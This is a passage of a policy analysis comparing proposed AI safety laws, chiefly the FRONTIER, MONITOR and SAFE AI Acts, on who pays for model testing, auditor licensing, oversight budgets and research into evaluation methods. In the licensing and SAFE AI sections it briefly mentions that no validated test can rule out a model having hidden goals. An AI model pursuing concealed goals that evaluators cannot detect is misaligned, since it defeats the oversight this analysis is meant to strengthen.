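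These rules would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report or hiring a firm that owns its shares, but not from replacing a strict auditor the next year. An auditor that hoped to keep the client would still have a reason to be lenient, even if every payment were fixed in advance.

The audit is also narrow, because it checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

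The second level deals with that question, but only for "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. They must also retain a licensed IVO to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The developer still picks the IVO, but it has less control over the rest of the process:

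- The regulator sets minimum requirements for the assessment, and the IVO must describe any limits on what it could examine.
- The IVO decides how often to report, at least once every six months.
- The IVO sends each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress a bad one.
- The developer may redact the public version, but the regulator can review redactions that officials consider too broad.

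The regulator could also order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, like the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill does not specify who would pay for them. A developer ordered to obtain one would presumably have to pay. If the regulator ordered an IVO to produce one, payment would depend on the IVO's contract, and the IVO and the developer might dispute the cost.

IVOs would face little risk from lawsuits. The bill protects them from claims over catastrophic harm unless a victim can prove by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A hospital that lost only money because of a careless assessment could not sue. This protection may persuade cautious firms to enter a new market, but it also reduces the penalty for being wrong. The main remaining penalty would be losing the licence, so deterrence would depend heavily on how well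 the regulator checked the IVOs.

### A licence that may be impossible to grant

To license an IVO, the regulator would have to find that every part of the IVO's plan, including its benchmarks and methods, is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. On some open questions, no applicant could honestly meet that standard. For example, nobody has a validated method for ruling out hidden goals.

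If the regulator applied the standard strictly, it might not license any IVOs. Very large developers would then continue without this assessment, because the duty to retain an IVO starts only after the regulator has licensed one that can take another client. The bill therefore gives a strict regulator a reason to lower its standard and license methods that may not work, since a weak assessment may seem better than none.

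The bill defines an acceptable level of mitigation as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $300 million and the worst plausible disaster would do $10 billion of harm. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1% and fails if it is 5%. An IVO that cannot tell which is right cannot apply the definition, however carefully it works.

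The IVO can report that limitation, but the bill does not require approval before release. A developer must respond to recommended corrections within 14 days, and the IVO then gives its opinion on the response. The regulator's rules could make some corrections compulsory. Otherwise, an inconclusive assessment would not stop a release.

The Secretary of Commerce could stop a deployment with an emergency order, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary can renew a final order on a fresh finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The government therefore bears the burden of proof, so an open question will usually favour release. But the Secretary does not need a published test method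 to issue an order, so a danger revealed by internal messages or a real incident could be enough.

The bill provides one indirect way to pay for method research. Each IVO must explain how it will keep its methods up to date, and the regulator must revoke its licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. IVOs would have to recover the cost of new methods through the fees they charge very large developers.

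If four IVOs each spent $5 million on their own version of the same test, their clients would pay $20 million in total, and nobody would have checked the four versions against each other. An IVO would also have a commercial reason to keep a good test to itself. Its reports must describe the methods it used, but the public copy can omit trade secrets.

### Large duties and a small fee

The strongest criticism of the July bill's funding starts with the regulator's workload. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks, rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework needs fresh attention. The office would also have to set up confidential channels for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks in that time. It would then review developers' reports, license IVOs, settle disputes over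 redactions and advise on emergency orders.

None of the bill's nine sections authorises money for this. Large developers would pay one fee, which would cover only the cost of registering them. If the office employed 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, and two of them handled registration, the fee would raise $500,000 of a $10 million budget, or 5%. By comparison, user fees cover 77% of the FDA's drug review costs.

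Even that $500,000 might not reach the office. US agencies generally must send the money they collect to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it. The bill requires the office to charge enough to "offset" its registration costs, but its fee clause does not expressly let the office keep or spend the money. Fines normally go to the Treasury too.

In June, only weeks before the July bill, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that gave most of the work to CAISI. It authorised $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, at least ten times its current budget. It also included wider powers to charge fees and special hiring rules that allowed higher pay for technical experts. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft covered many other subjects, from AI literacy to international standards. The July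 bill dropped the funding and the hiring rules and did not mention CAISI. Commerce would have to build a new office during the 180 days.

A missing authorisation does not prevent Congress from funding an office. In the US system, an authorisation permits spending up to a certain amount, while a separate appropriation supplies the money. Under the June draft's $100 million authorisation, Congress could therefore have provided $10 million or nothing. It could also fund the July bill's office through the yearly budget without any authorisation. CAISI already receives money this way, although Congress has yet to establish it in law.

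This is harder to rely on now because Congress is funding the government through stopgap bills, under which agencies usually cannot start new programmes. If the FRONTIER Act passed while such a bill was in force, the 180-day period could begin before the office was allowed to spend anything. The Commerce Department might lend it staff, but few of them would have practised the science they were writing licensing rules for.

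The July bill lets the regulator charge for the cost of administering "this subsection", which covers registration. A small change that made the clause refer to the whole Act and let the office keep the money would remove much of the problem. Ten large developers could then cover a $10 million budget by paying $1 million each.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, which affects funding as well as safety. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. New York's office, which can charge developers, might have lost much of its work to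 a federal office that mostly could not charge them.

However, keeping the state laws does not fund the federal regulator. The revision would resolve the criticism only if it provided for appropriations or fees that covered licensing and oversight as well as registration. If it adds to the regulator's duties without either, the shortage will get worse.

### A separate bill for the testing centre

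A different bill would authorise some of the missing money. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), before the House of Representatives, would establish a federal centre for AI research, development and evaluation. On 25 June, the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call.

This bill is the closest Congress has come to creating a lasting centre for method research. A centre established by law is harder to close or rename than one that exists at the Commerce Department's discretion, so it could plan longer studies. But the bill would not make developers pay for the work or require reviewers to use the results, so on its own it might lead to better tests that no developer had to use. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, it would have a review system with little research behind it.

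### Two stronger bills

Two proposals from late 2026 would give the government much more power over releases. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their bill on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since circulated it as a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. It covers powers rather than budgets, but the powers largely determine which costs someone will have to pay.

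The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would rely on IVOs for the evaluations. Requiring approval moves the burden of proof to the developer. If no valid test exists, the developer would have to wait unless the regulator accepted weaker evidence.

Checking applications might cost relatively little. If developers submitted 36 applications a year and each took four reviewers one month to check, the regulator would need 12 full-time reviewers. At $250,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, which a fee of about $83,000 per application would cover. By comparison, the FDA charges $4.6 million for a drug application with clinical data. The regulator's fee would need to be higher if reviewers had to repeat the tests, and it would not cover the research needed to know whether the tests work.

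The SAFE AI Act would cost the government more because federal evaluators would do the testing. They would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. At the same rate, placing ten evaluators in each of six companies would cost $15 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget. Taxpayers would pay for this unless the final text allowed fees. The benefit is that developers would no longer choose their evaluators, though the evaluators would need protection from political pressure.

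The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or limit the "inputs" to their development. CAISI could use these limits even without a valid test of danger. For example, officials can count the chips used to train a model, though nobody can yet measure whether it has hidden goals. A limit on computing would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones, but officials could enforce it while the research continued.

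Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and see delay as its biggest problem. The Secretary of Commerce could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's trend continues, the length of task that models can complete would grow 32-fold in that time. Congress could make better use of the delay by funding validation studies from the first day, so that evaluators would have better tests when they started work.

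### Which costs each measure covers

The table shows who would pay under each measure. For the two newest bills, some entries are inferences from who would do the work.

| Measure | Who pays for model testing | Who pays for review | Who funds method research | Who picks the outside evaluator | If no valid method exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer | EU budget for official review; developer for outside evaluators | Public experts help, with no set research budget | Developer, though the AI Office can appoint its own experts | Developer allows for the uncertainty; the Commission can intervene |
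| California SB 53 | Developer | State | No dedicated fund; a public computing cluster if the legislature pays for it | Developer, if it uses one | Developer can release |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Large developers, through fees | No dedicated fund | Developer, if it uses one | Developer can release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Probably the developer, for audits from 2028 | No dedicated fund | Probably the developer | Developer can probably release |
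| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer | Developer for auditors and IVOs; taxpayers for nearly all of the regulator's work | IVOs, which would pass the cost on to clients | Developer, from licensed IVOs if it is very large | Developer can release unless the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Probably the developer | Probably the developer for IVOs; unclear for the regulator | Unclear | Unclear | Developer waits for approval |
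| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer for its own tests; probably taxpayers for government tests | Probably taxpayers | CAISI would need some research to set standards | Government | Government can block release or limit development |

Lawmakers have found the cost of model testing easiest to assign, because whoever they require to test a model also has to pay for the testing. The same is true of requirements to have an auditor. Neither requirement needs a new tax or budget item, which may be why both are so common in these measures.

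Research on testing methods has no obvious payer. The EU's AI Act requires developers to use state-of-the-art tests, but they can all comply by using the same inadequate tests if no better ones exist. The requirement becomes stricter only when someone else improves the tests. Neither the AI Act, California's SB 53 nor the July FRONTIER Act requires developers to pay into a shared fund for this research.

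The FRONTIER Act contains a definition that such a fund could use. It counts a developer's spending on AI training, security and evaluation whether or not accountants treat it as capital spending, so the definition should include rented computing, which a levy on capital spending would miss. A developer that only just qualified as very large would average about $3.3 billion of such spending a year, and a 0.05% levy would take about $1.7 million. The July bill uses the definition only to decide which developers it covers.
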